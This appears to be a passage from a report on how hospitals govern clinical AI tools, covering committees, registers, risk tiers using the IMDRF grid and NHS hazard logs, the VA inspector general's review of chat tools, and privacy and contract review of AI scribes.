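Many hospitals already have a committee for clinical decision support, meaning the alerts, reminders and order templates in the electronic health record. These committees know how staff respond to alerts and often keep an inventory. NYU Langone's committee moved its inventory from a spreadsheet to a data management platform that can send each alert's owner a link to review how often the alert fires (*Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*). At another hospital, the existing committee used analysis tools that came with the record system to screen its alerts for faults and correct one (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*).

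A hospital might create a new committee because AI brings in tools and questions that its decision support committee may never have handled. A scribe, for example, is a different kind of tool from an alert, and radiology may buy image-reading software without involving the team that runs the health record. The existing committee may also lack a statistician or a privacy lawyer. UW Health created its AI committee only after it had several models in use, and Liao and colleagues doubt that they could have justified one earlier.

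Duke started with a separate body for AI but soon merged it with technology governance because both were looking for the same things, its chief health information officer told HealthLeaders. It now has a single intake for all technology decisions and adds oversight when AI is involved, according to healthsystemCIO's *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). A hospital with few AI tools would probably do better to start by extending a decision support committee that already works well, provided the committee widens its membership and remit. The evidence for either a separate or an extended committee comes only from individual hospitals' accounts, and no one has compared their effects on patient safety.

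### Where the committee gets its power

Michigan ties IT resources to the committee's endorsement. The IT department looks to the committee for guidance before it assigns staff or money to an AI project. This is easy to enforce when a tool can't run without IT's help, such as a sepsis model that needs a live feed from the health record. The approach fails when a tool doesn't need IT, such as a chatbot in a web browser or a cloud service that a department pays for itself.

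A policy can cover those tools too. Duke requires every algorithm that may affect care to be registered, and Hackensack Meridian Health requires a structured evaluation of all AI, whether its own staff or a vendor developed it. But a policy works only if staff know about and follow it, and a doctor who doesn't think of a phone app as "AI" will not submit a request.

UCI Health in California reviews AI tools through its purchasing process. Vendors complete a questionnaire on privacy, transparency and bias, and data scientists and AI researchers help vet the answers before the proposal reaches the AI committee. The hospital also makes a "second pass" over algorithms that come inside its record system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* A purchasing review alone could miss these algorithms, because a new feature in existing software may need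 neither a purchase nor much IT work.

These methods catch different tools, so combining them protects a hospital best. The policy should state that no AI tool enters care without a register entry. Purchasing staff can then refuse to sign a contract, and IT staff can refuse to connect a tool or switch on a feature, until the entry exists.

### The request form

A good request form is short enough for a busy clinician to complete but gives the committee enough detail to refuse the request. The form below, for an AI scribe at an imaginary hospital, combines questions that these hospitals ask with details specific to scribes.

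| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester and clinical owner | Lead physician of the heart clinic, with a named deputy |
| Problem and current practice | Doctors type notes after clinic, often in the evening |
| Proposed use | Draft a note from the recorded consultation for the doctor to correct and sign |
| Uses not requested | Discharge summaries, suggested diagnoses, orders, visits with an interpreter |
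| Users and patients | 12 doctors; adults at follow-up visits, about 900 visits a month |
| Product and source | Purchased; vendor, product name, version and the features to be switched on |
| Input and output | Audio in; draft note out, placed in the health record after sign-off |
| Possible harms | Wrong drug or dose, missing allergy, invented finding |
| Safeguards | Doctor checks drugs and allergies against the record before signing |
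| Patient data | Recordings go to the vendor's servers; storage time and contract not yet confirmed |
| Evidence | Vendor's own tests; nothing yet from this clinic |
| Fairness | Accuracy unknown for patients with strong accents or speech difficulties |
| Measures of success | Time spent on notes; errors per 100 notes checked against the recording |
| Reasons to stop | Any serious harm, or more errors than the limit agreed before the pilot |
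| Alternatives | Scribe feature in the existing record system; better note templates |
| Help needed | IT to connect the product to the record; a trainer for two weeks |
| Choice for patients | Staff ask before recording; a patient who declines keeps the same appointment |

The field for possible harms needs particular care when the tool is a scribe, because the requester is likely to think of the scribe as a typing aid. Duke's review template includes an overall assessment of risk and benefit that covers hallucinations (false content that the AI makes up), missed cases and false alarms (Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024)).

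The list of uses not requested shows staff what the approval doesn't cover, so they can tell when they need to submit a new request. The number of users matters because an AI scribe can spread quickly once a hospital has a contract. Duke announced a rollout to 5,000 clinicians at more than 150 clinics (*Duke Health’s Eric Poon, M.D., on Roll-Out of AI-Based Documentation Tool*, Healthcare Innovation, 2025).

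Vendors can supply some of the answers on a model card, a standard summary of a tool's intended use, training data and fairness results. CHAI, the nonprofit that co-wrote the Joint Commission's guidance, has created a public registry of these cards. A listing means that the vendor filled in the card correctly, but the model may still be untested on the hospital's patients, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* points out.

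### The register entry

The request form records what someone wanted to do. The register has to show what is running now, who is responsible for it and what the committee allowed. If the committee approves a pilot of the scribe, its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Draft notes for adult follow-up visits in the heart clinic |
| Clinical owner | Lead physician, by name; deputy, by name |
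| Technical owner | Manager of clinical applications, by name |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, installed March 2; suggested diagnoses switched off |
| Risk tier | The level the committee assigned, with the date |
| Status | Pilot; decision due June 30 |
| Conditions | Doctor signs every note; clinic checks 25 notes a week |
| Evidence | Links to the request, security review and test results |
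| Changes | Date and nature of each change, and who decided whether to retest |
| Fallback | Doctors type their notes; either owner can switch the scribe off |
| Outside trigger for review | The patient safety office can require the committee to look again |

Many hospitals have a committee but no good register. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey by an association of health IT executives and the company Censinet, in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee and 10% had an automated inventory of the tools in use. Some of the others may keep a list by hand, but these lists go out of date whenever someone forgets to report a change. The register should also include refused and retired tools, so that a second department doesn't spend months on a product the committee has already rejected.

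A tool needs a clinical owner because the IT department can see that it is running but usually can't judge whether it still helps patients. UW Health once used a model to predict crowded days in an emergency department and call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers rose, the hospital increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the call-in shift, so it retired the model. A technical check would have given no reason to remove it, because the software had not failed. The owner also has to act on complaints and decide when to switch the tool off. A named person with a deputy is better than a department, because everyone in a department can easily ignore a message sent to the whole group.

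The version matters because test results apply only to the version that the hospital tested. The two versions of Epic's sepsis model got very different results in outside studies, so the committee can't tell which results to rely on if the register lists only "Epic sepsis model". The entry should also include settings, since the same version produces a different number of alerts with a different cut-off. Duke asks teams to document changes to a tool's inputs, interface, recommended thresholds or the decisions it supports, because any of these could change how regulators treat the tool (Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024)). The vendor of a cloud product may update the model without any action by the hospital, so the contract has to require notice of updates.

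### Patients and the public

A hospital can do all of this and still leave out the people whose care the tool affects. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that a tool can be safe, legal and approved and still lack legitimacy. Regulators and committees establish that a hospital is permitted to use a tool, but using it also involves value judgments, such as which patients get priority and which errors are tolerable. Often nobody takes responsibility for justifying such a judgment to the public, in which case the paper calls it an "unclaimed decision".

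Software that sorts referrals by urgency may classify them accurately by its own definition of "urgent", but that definition determines who waits longer, and accuracy doesn't show that it is fair. Individual consent doesn't solve the problem either, because a patient who refuses to have an AI scribe record the visit may still be in a queue that an algorithm has ordered.

Liu and Liu propose three minimum conditions for any tool with serious consequences:

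- The people it affects can find out that the hospital uses it.
- Some of them have a say before the hospital fixes its purpose and terms of use.
- Someone outside the team that runs the tool can trigger a formal review.

Patient members on the committee could help with the second condition, and the frameworks that Hussein and colleagues reviewed generally recommend including them. None of the hospitals compared here lists patient members in its published design. Michigan lists its Office of Patient Experience as a consulting guest without a vote. UC Davis and Duke name no patients among their members, and UW Health relies on a law professor, equity staff and contact with bioethicists. Loufek and colleagues acknowledge that Mayo's board has no direct link to patient review, and attribute this to the proprietary products and business risks the board discusses. Having patient members sign a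 confidentiality agreement might solve that problem.

One or two patients on a committee can't represent everyone, and they may join after the important choices have been made. Liu and Liu therefore want the hospital to state in advance how much influence patients will have. For a low-impact tool that patients can easily avoid, it may be enough for patients to give advice and for the hospital to reply with reasons. For a high-impact tool that patients can't avoid, they suggest giving patient representatives the power to require reconsideration or pause the launch.

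A public register serves the first condition. Each entry would identify the tool, its vendor, purpose and accountable owner, summarize the local tests, and explain how to complain or ask for a human to reconsider a decision. Researchers at Duke have proposed that local registers feed a national one, similar to the ClinicalTrials.gov database of medical studies (Duke Health's *Publications*). CHAI's registry can't fill this role because it describes products but doesn't show which hospitals use them or for what. There is some evidence that patients want this information. In a 2023 survey of US adults cited by Liu and Liu, 62.7% rated it "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important. But hospitals would still need to consult patients, because a register gives them no part in the decisions it lists.

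The objection is strongest for tools that ration resources such as appointments or specialist attention. It is weaker for a scribe that patients can refuse without disadvantage, and a hospital that held a full consultation on every such tool would soon exhaust its volunteers. For this reason, the paper recommends shorter review for optional, low-impact uses. It also states that its framework is untested and could delay useful tools and favor large hospitals. A small hospital could start by putting the proposal to its existing patient advisory group, interviewing a few patients whom the group doesn't represent, listing the tool on an existing web page, and naming the safety lead as the person who receives concerns.

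## Sorting tools by risk

Once a request is in the register, the committee assigns it a risk tier, which decides how much of the remaining review the hospital carries out. If the committee sets the tier too low, the hospital may skip the test that would have found a fault, and the register will still show a tool that passed every check it needed. If the committee sets it too high, analysts spend weeks on a tool that could hardly hurt anyone. A hospital could link its tiers to the checks like this:

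| Tier | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Low | Security review; the owner confirms each year that the use has not changed |
| Medium | The same, plus a test on local records and a pilot |
| High | The same, plus a silent trial where the tool allows one, a vote of the full committee and closer monitoring |

Every row includes a security review because the tier measures harm from wrong, late or missing output, which has little to do with privacy. A model that predicts missed appointments may pose almost no clinical risk but still send thousands of patients' details to a vendor.

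A tool's risk tier also affects how accurate it has to be. Reviewers at UC Davis ask whether a model is "acceptably accurate relative to the degree of risk" (Williams et al.), so they could reject a sepsis alert for an error rate they would accept in a scheduling tool.

### The device regulators' grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a grid for sorting medical software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It has no legal force of its own, but hospitals can use it, and the UC Davis committee asks for the IMDRF category of each proposed implementation. The method has five steps:

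1. **Describe the use:** what the output is for, which patients it concerns and who will act on it.
2. **Rate the patient's situation.** It is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. It is serious if the condition is usually curable and rarely so urgent, but mistakes could lead to unnecessary procedures or lasting harm. It is non-serious if the condition changes slowly and needs only minor treatment.
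3. **Rate the role of the output.** It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on it at once or soon. It drives care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by picking up early signs of disease. It informs care if it sets out options or gathers information without prompting early action.
4. **Read the category from the grid,** where IV is the highest impact and I the lowest.
5. **Take the highest category** if the tool will serve patients in several situations.

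| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that reads brain scans to choose the treatment for an acute stroke is in Category IV, while software that stores old blood pressure readings for a doctor to look at later is in Category I.

The AI scribe requested for the heart clinic could omit from its draft a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned. Most follow-up patients are in a serious but not critical situation. If the note is only background reading, it informs care and the scribe is in Category I. But if another doctor will consult the note when choosing a drug, the note supports the safe use of medicines, which IMDRF counts as driving care, and the scribe is in Category II. Used this way in an emergency department, where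 many patients are critical, the same scribe would be in Category III.

The committee therefore has to know how staff use notes. Category II is the safer choice for the clinic because information in notes usually gets reused elsewhere. The charity Patient Safety Learning warns that staff may copy a false detail into referral letters, discharge summaries and later notes, and that a missing allergy can put a patient at immediate risk.

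The grid covers only software with a medical purpose, so a scribe that only transcribes and summarizes is strictly outside it, although a hospital can still use its two ratings. The grid also leaves out how likely the software is to fail. IMDRF defended a similar approach in a 2025 supplement, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, which notes that experts have no agreed way to calculate that probability. The supplement suggests assuming that the software will fail and estimating the chance of harm from other factors.

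IMDRF also advises setting the category before considering any safeguards, so the committee can't use a doctor's signature on each note as a reason to move the scribe down to Category I. This is sensible because the hospital uses the tier to decide how thoroughly to test such safeguards.

### The English hazard log

The hazard log that English trusts must keep under DCB0160 has a row for each hazard, so it takes longer to complete but gives the committee more information. At RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, the clinical safety officer runs a workshop with clinical and IT staff to identify hazards, then records them in the log. If the participants conclude that a system does not affect safety, the trust records that decision too.

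For each hazard, staff rate how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. They then look up the score in a matrix such as this one, from a safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood of harm | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
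| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the trust must reduce the risk. A 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical, and a 2 only if reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. A 1 needs no action. Severity depends partly on how many patients are affected. The death of one patient is major, and the death of several is catastrophic.

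The likelihood in the log is the likelihood of harm, which is lower than the likelihood of an error. For the missing allergy to hurt someone, the scribe has to omit it, the doctor has to sign the note without noticing, and a later prescriber has to rely on the note and choose the wrong drug. The patient then has to react badly. The heart clinic's entry might look like this, with scores chosen for illustration:

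| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Draft note omits a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Possible causes | Background noise; an unfamiliar brand name; a summary that drops a passing remark |
| Clinical impact | A prescriber relies on the note, and the patient has a severe reaction and could die |
| Existing controls | The health record warns about allergies already on its list, but not about one mentioned for the first time at this visit |
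| Score before new controls | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
| New controls | The doctor asks about allergies and enters any new one in the list during the visit; the clinic checks 25 notes a week against the recordings |
| Score after new controls | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 |
| Owner and status | Lead physician; open until the first month of checks is complete |

A missed allergy could also cause only a rash, which is minor harm to one patient and scores 2 at the same likelihood. Staff then have to decide which outcome to record. One NHS safety case used the highest combined score, which here is the 3 for a possible death.

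The matrix also shows why the doctor's signature is not enough. A doctor who reads a draft can correct a wrong dose, but a missing allergy is much harder to notice. If the signature only lowers the likelihood from medium to low, the score stays at 3. Entering the allergy directly in the list lowers the risk more because the prescriber no longer depends on the note. But rating the likelihood "very low" is a guess until the clinic has checked some notes.

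Wider use can also raise the score. Suppose an update makes the scribe drop allergies from many notes. In one clinic with 12 doctors, the chance that this kills several patients before anyone notices is very low, which gives catastrophic harm a score of 3. If thousands of clinicians use the scribe, the committee might raise the likelihood to low, which would raise the score to 4. The hospital would then have to add controls, such as testing each update, before accepting the risk.

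### Where hazard scores can mislead

Risk scores from different hospitals may not be comparable. Some English trusts score risks in their general risk registers by multiplying consequence by likelihood. In Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Risk rating Score Guide Matrix* (2023), for example, a consequence of 3 and a likelihood of 3 give a rating of 9. A score of 4 would be low under that method but is unacceptable in the matrix above.

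Percentages make likelihood ratings more precise only if staff say what they are percentages of. United Lincolnshire Hospitals NHS Trust's *Risk Scoring Guide* (2018) has a band for probabilities between 0.1% and 1%, and a lower band for anything rarer. The imaginary heart clinic has about 900 visits a month. If its staff applied the percentages to each visit, a hazard with a probability just under 0.1% would fall in the lowest band and still harm about 11 patients a year. For a tool that runs thousands of times, the expected number of harms per year is easier to judge.

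Staff also disagree about what "before controls" means. The consultancy Safehand found that the columns for initial risk and existing controls vary enormously between organizations (*Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, 2025). RDaSH defines initial risk as the risk with the controls that are already in place and will stay. Another trust might leave out all controls and get a higher score for the same scribe. Either definition can work, but the trust should record in the log which one it uses, and staff should not count a control that exists only in a policy.

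Some of this may change, because NHS England consulted on revising the standard until September 11, 2026 (*Clinical Risk Management*, 2018). The trade outlet HTN reports that one question was whether to adopt different risk standards instead. NHS England has also promised example hazard logs for scribes during 2026 and 2027, so each trust might not have to write its own from scratch.

### Four tools compared

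A hospital could first sort tools with the grid, since the request form already contains most of the answers, and then complete a hazard log for any tool that might reach the medium or high tier. In the table below, Category I or a score of 1 or 2 is low, Category II or a score of 3 is medium, and anything higher is high. If the methods disagree, the tool gets the higher tier. The scores are illustrative and assume no new controls.

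| Tool and use | Grid category | Main hazard | Hazard score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-show model that picks patients for a reminder call | None, because it has no medical purpose | A patient gets no call and misses a routine visit | 2 (minor, medium) | Low |
| AI scribe that drafts notes in one clinic | II | A note omits an allergy | 3 (major, medium) | Medium |
| Sepsis alert on all adult wards | III | Staff rely on the alert, and it misses several cases | 4 (catastrophic, low) | High |
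| General-purpose chat tool that any clinician may use to draft notes | II; III if emergency staff use it | Many staff copy a prompt that leaves out allergies | 4 (catastrophic, low) | High |

The chat tool is in a higher risk tier than the scribe, even though both draft notes, because it has no fixed task for the hospital to test. Each clinician writes or borrows a prompt, the instruction that tells the tool what to produce, so the quality of the notes can vary between clinicians. The hospital could lower the chat tool's tier by approving it for one clinic with one tested prompt.

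### Why the tier belongs to the use

IMDRF's 2025 supplement treats two identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. For example, if a clinic uses the no-show model to choose whom to phone, a wrong prediction means a patient misses a reminder. If it uses the predictions to double-book appointments, patients who do turn up may wait longer or get a shorter visit, and in a cancer clinic a postponed visit could delay treatment. A register entry that rated the model "low" without naming the use would apply that rating to both uses.

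The sepsis alert would also need a new tier if the hospital let it order antibiotics without a clinician's approval. Its output would then treat patients in a critical situation, which would put it in Category IV even though the model and its accuracy were the same.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that a user's typed instructions can unintentionally take a scribe beyond its intended purpose. For example, a doctor who asks for a tidier summary "with next steps" may get treatment suggestions that nobody has assessed. Suppliers are supposed to build in limits, but the hospital should test such requests itself.

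The committee should set the tier again when any of these things happens:

- Another department, patient group or type of staff starts to use the tool.
- The vendor changes the model or adds a function, or the hospital changes a setting.
- Staff begin to use the output for a different decision.
- The tool starts to act without a person's approval.
- The number of users grows well beyond what the committee assessed.
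- A safeguard disappears, for example because a pharmacist no longer checks the notes.
- An incident or near miss reveals a hazard that is not in the log.

RDaSH applies its process to every update, upgrade and local customization, and reviews each risk at least once a year. But it doesn't assess older systems until they come up for renewal, so a risk score built into a long-running product could go years without being assessed. A hospital with many older tools would do better to give each a provisional risk tier now and assess the high-risk ones first.

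### The Veterans Health Administration's chat tools

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and clinics for military veterans. It had a working system of risk tiers but applied it to one product and not to others that did similar work. The VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began investigating in October 2025 and published its findings in June 2026 as *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

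Federal agencies sort their AI uses under a 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. The memo's examples include diagnosis and treatment. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) rated 215 of the 367 uses in its 2025 inventory as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*.

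One of them was Ambient AI Scribe, which VHA was piloting. The rating required VA to test the scribe before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users and arrange human oversight. VA also had to offer a way to appeal and take feedback from users and the public.

VA also gave staff two general-purpose chat tools: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. It allowed staff to enter patient information in both, and its AI teams supported clinical use with training and tip sheets. But it did not rate either tool as high-impact, so none of the scribe's safeguards applied. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for the result.

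VA OIG rejected the comparison between chat tools and search engines. A search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool combines and rewrites its sources into something new, such as an entry in a patient's record drafted from the transcript of a visit. The scribe does the same. The leaders could have argued that a draft checked by a clinician is not a "principal basis" for a decision, but that argument would also have exempted the scribe.

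The evidence of clinical use came from an app where staff shared their prompts. VA OIG classed 79 of the 135 prompts there as clinical, of which 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing patient care and six for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the sample can't show how often clinicians used the tools, and VA had no way to measure that. But it does show that drafting notes was a familiar use, which the committee setting the tools' risk tier would have needed to know.

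The inspectors also looked for signs of harm in VHA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. They found no reports that mentioned AI. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might file an incident under its outcome without knowing that a chat tool had written the note. VHA also could not look for harm by starting with AI-drafted records, because nothing in the records identified them. VA OIG found a risk to patients and cited research on errors in AI-drafted notes, but it did not document any injuries.

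VHA's own safety specialists could have raised these problems earlier. The leaders who introduced the chat tools did not coordinate with the National Center for Patient Safety, whose AI lead recalled only one meeting with VHA's digital health office on the subject. In 2025 the center asked for an AI category in the reporting system, which VHA shares with the military, but got no decision. In January 2026 the inspector general considered the matter urgent enough to issue an early warning that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from these tools (*Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

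The leaders cited federal instructions to remove barriers to innovation as their reason. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG agreed that this was consistent with the 2025 memo's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. But the memo also requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risk, and VA OIG concluded that the leaders had not recognized how staff were using the tools. A VA official had told Nextgov after the January warning that clinicians use AI only as support and that staff always make the decisions about care. Having staff make the decisions is a safeguard, but a clinician can still decide wrongly if the note omits an allergy.

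The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. They used structured prompts that had been evaluated beforehand and checked the output against the originals. They judged that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. This is consistent with their criticism of VA, because summarizing an interview for an inspector and drafting a patient's record are different uses of the same product.

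VHA agreed to three recommendations, the first only "in principle", and set April 2027 as the target for all of them:

1. Define which clinical uses of general-purpose chat tools it permits, who oversees them and how it will reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should apply to chat tools in clinical work.
3. Build AI risks into its existing patient safety programs, and train staff to recognize and report them.

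Its plans include performance tests before deployment, ongoing monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. The patient safety center is also working to add an AI category to the reporting system. In its published response, VHA promises "transparency mechanisms" but does not specifically commit to tagging notes drafted with AI. Without tags, the new category will depend on staff noticing that a chat tool played a part.

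## Privacy and security review

Once a tool has a risk tier, specialists review its security. They need to finish before the pilot, because even a pilot with 12 doctors sends data from real consultations to the vendor. NHS England lets trusts pilot scribes for up to four months, but the supplier must still meet every requirement during the pilot.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) describes this review in detail for US hospitals that buy AI from outside. The council is a coalition of health organizations that advises the government on threats to the sector. Hospital staff wrote the guide with people from device makers, insurers and security companies. One of the guide's two leaders works for Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals. The guide is voluntary expert advice. Its model questionnaire for vendors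 has 69 questions, but a small hospital can start with a shorter baseline set.

### Drawing the data flow

The reviewers first map everywhere patient data goes. For the scribe the imaginary heart clinic requested, the map runs from the microphone to the health record, and then to the copies the vendor keeps.

| Step | Does data leave the hospital? | Control at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A phone or computer records the visit | No, if the hospital manages the device | No personal phones; staff tell the patient first and don't record anyone who objects |
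| 2. The app sends the audio to the vendor's cloud | **Yes** | Signed contract; encryption; an agreed country for the servers |
| 3. Speech software turns the audio into a transcript | **Again**, if another company runs the software | The same contract terms for that company; deletion of the audio on an agreed schedule |
| 4. A language model drafts the note | **Again**, if another company runs the model | Removal of names first, where possible; no storage or training by the model company |
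| 5. The draft returns to the doctor's screen | No, it comes back | The doctor checks it; the hospital's software treats it as untrusted text |
| 6. The approved note enters the health record | No | Permission to write only this kind of note, for this patient; a log entry |
| 7. The vendor keeps the transcript and logs | Copies stay outside | Deletion after the doctor signs the note, including from backups |
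| 8. The vendor's staff open a transcript to fix a fault | **Yes**, to new people and perhaps another country | The hospital's permission each time; a log of who looked |

Two vendors' assessments for NHS customers show how much scribes differ in handling patient data. Boldt-Christmas, Robinson and Åstrand (2025) report in Tandem Health's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* that Tandem deletes the audio within five minutes of processing it but keeps the transcript on Microsoft servers in the EU for as long as the organization is a customer. After 30 days, it uses software to remove names, addresses and identity numbers. According to Heidi Health's *Data Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), Heidi replaces such details with codes before its model drafts the note, and hosts UK customers' data in the UK. Each clinician decides how long to keep the transcripts.

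Tandem's transcripts stay identifiable for a month, but Heidi's could stay identifiable for years if a doctor never deletes them, so a trust using Heidi would have to set its own limit. Both documents are more than a year old, so a hospital should ask for the current versions before relying on them.

The drawing is also useful to patients. York Hospitals, an NHS trust, publishes a table of its AI tools that shows what data each one uses and where the data goes. The entry for software that routes phone calls by listening to the caller lists the UK as the location and Google as a subcontractor.

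### The companies behind the vendor

The company that signs the contract may not be the one that processes the data. Accurx, for example, sells NHS organizations a scribe "powered by Tandem", and Tandem uses Microsoft's servers. A trust that buys from Accurx could have patient data at all three companies, and a promise from Accurx protects patients only if it also binds Tandem and Microsoft.

The companies' statements can also be hard to reconcile. Accurx rules out using consultations to train AI models, while Boldt-Christmas and colleagues list product development among the reasons Tandem stores data. Both may be accurate, since product development is broader than training and Accurx may have negotiated its own terms. The trust should still get one written answer that covers every company in the chain.

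The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals identify the other companies by asking for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the product's AI features, the models behind them and any outside services they call. The hospital then checks that each company handling patient data has a suitable agreement. In England, Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026) gives family doctors advice and a template letter to suppliers. It says assurance reviewers may also ask for subcontractors' hazard logs and safety cases.

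A hospital can reduce the number of outside companies that handle patient data by running the model itself. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant that Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs on its own server. The assistant summarizes records and answers questions about them, and no patient data leaves the hospital's network. The server, which also does other work, cost $400,000, but the researchers estimate that smaller models could run on equipment costing less than $50,000.

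Running a model on site avoids involving outside companies, but a reviewer would still want to know where the hospital stores users' messages and who can read them. Griot and colleagues write that nothing persists after a session ends, yet the assistant displays past conversations, and the researchers could classify users' first messages.

### Settling the contract

In the United States, a vendor must sign a business associate agreement before it can receive patient data on a hospital's behalf. If the vendor refuses, the review ends. The council lists vendors' refusal to sign hospitals' agreements as a known problem.

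European and UK law separates the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which follows the controller's instructions. In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England expects the hospital to be the controller and to put its instructions to the supplier in a written agreement. A supplier that decides some of the purposes may become a joint controller. Heidi's assessment lists "Heidi Health" in the field for the controller's name. That may only reflect how the company filled in the form, but a trust should settle who the controller is before it signs.

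The council considers standard software contracts and business associate agreements inadequate for AI, mainly because the product keeps changing after the hospital has bought it. Its guide and sample clauses include these terms:

| Subject | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Training | No use of the hospital's data to train, test or improve any model without written consent that specifies the data and purpose |
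| Updates | Release notes 30 days ahead; a trial in the hospital's test system; the right to delay, refuse or reverse an update |
| Incidents | Notice within 2 hours if critical and 24 hours otherwise |
| Subcontractors | A full list, notice of changes and the right to reject a company |
| Audit | Inspection of the vendor's systems and data handling on 30 days' notice |
| Leaving | Data back within 30 days in a usable format; proof that the vendor destroyed its copies |

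Some of these terms will be hard to get. A vendor that runs one cloud version for all its customers may be unable to let a single hospital refuse an update. The hospital can still ask for notice, time to test, and the right to suspend the tool without paying for it. Security patches need a faster process because delaying a patch may be riskier than installing it. The council suggests 72 hours' notice for them.

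The council warns against inappropriate caps on damages when AI harms a patient, but its sample liability clause lifts the cap only for breaches of confidentiality or data security, privacy violations, intellectual property infringement, and gross negligence or willful misconduct. If an AI scribe omits an allergy because of an ordinary fault, the cap would still apply. A hospital that copies the clause should add patient harm to the exceptions. In England, the trust may have to pay the patient regardless of the contract, because it cannot delegate its duty of care, though it may be able to recover money from the supplier.

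### Storage, retention and reuse

NHS England tells hospitals to ask where the supplier stores the data and where people access it from, because a support engineer may open it from another country.

NHS England advises that a hospital can delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed the note, unless it needs them to check the tool's safety and accuracy. The heart clinic needs this exception because its hazard log relies on comparing 25 notes a week with the recordings, which would be impossible if the scribe deleted the audio within five minutes. Comparing the notes with the transcripts instead could miss a drug name that the speech software misheard, because it would be wrong in both. The clinic could ask the vendor to keep a small sample of recordings for a fixed period, and tell those patients. Privacy staff and the analysts who test accuracy should agree on this before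 anyone signs the contract.

If a UK patient asks for a copy of the recording, the hospital must pause deletion of that patient's data and be able to export it in a form the patient can use.

Reviewers need to look most closely at how vendors reuse patient data. Boldt-Christmas and colleagues write in one place that Tandem may use "anonymised" data to improve its service, and in another that the data may be pseudonymised. The difference matters because UK law still treats pseudonymised data as personal data. They also acknowledge that removing names does not guarantee anonymity, since other details can together identify someone. Heidi also uses aggregated, de-identified information from consultations to improve its models. NHS England wants hospitals to ensure that suppliers use patient data only for the individual's care, so a trust would have to question both vendors' reuse of data.

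Training a model on transcripts is difficult to reverse. A vendor can delete a transcript from its database, but traces may remain in any model already trained on it. The council wants vendors to destroy such models when the contract ends, but a vendor is unlikely to destroy a model that serves all its customers. The hospital is therefore better off banning the training at the start.

### Access rights and logs

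The Brussels assistant illustrates limited access. When a doctor opens it from a patient's record, the record system issues a temporary pass based on the doctor's role, the selected patient and the permissions the hospital has given the assistant. The assistant can retrieve only what the doctor could already see, and the hospital can audit what the assistant retrieves.

Reviewers should check that a log shows who used the tool, for which patient, and in which version. They should also check that staff can find AI-drafted notes later, which the Veterans Health Administration could not do. NHS England suggests that letters and summaries include a line crediting the scribe. For scribes with no link to the record system, it suggests a code labeled "Audio Dictation", but that code may not separate AI notes from ordinary dictation.

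Access settings need rechecking after each update, because the council warns that updates can reset them to their defaults. A hospital may also have to set limits on a tool it never chose to install. NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* for Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat records that Microsoft rolled the chatbot out to all users of the NHS's shared email and office system under their existing licenses. NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) for Copilot Studio, which staff can use to build their own agents, restricts access only to selected people in each organization.

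### Agents that use a staff member's login

Suppose the heart clinic adds an agent that reschedules appointments, and a receptionist lets it use their account. The login determines what the session can open, but it proves only that someone or something presented valid credentials, not that the receptionist chose an action, saw the result or was at the desk. If the agent cancels the wrong patient's scan, the log will record the cancellation under the receptionist's name.

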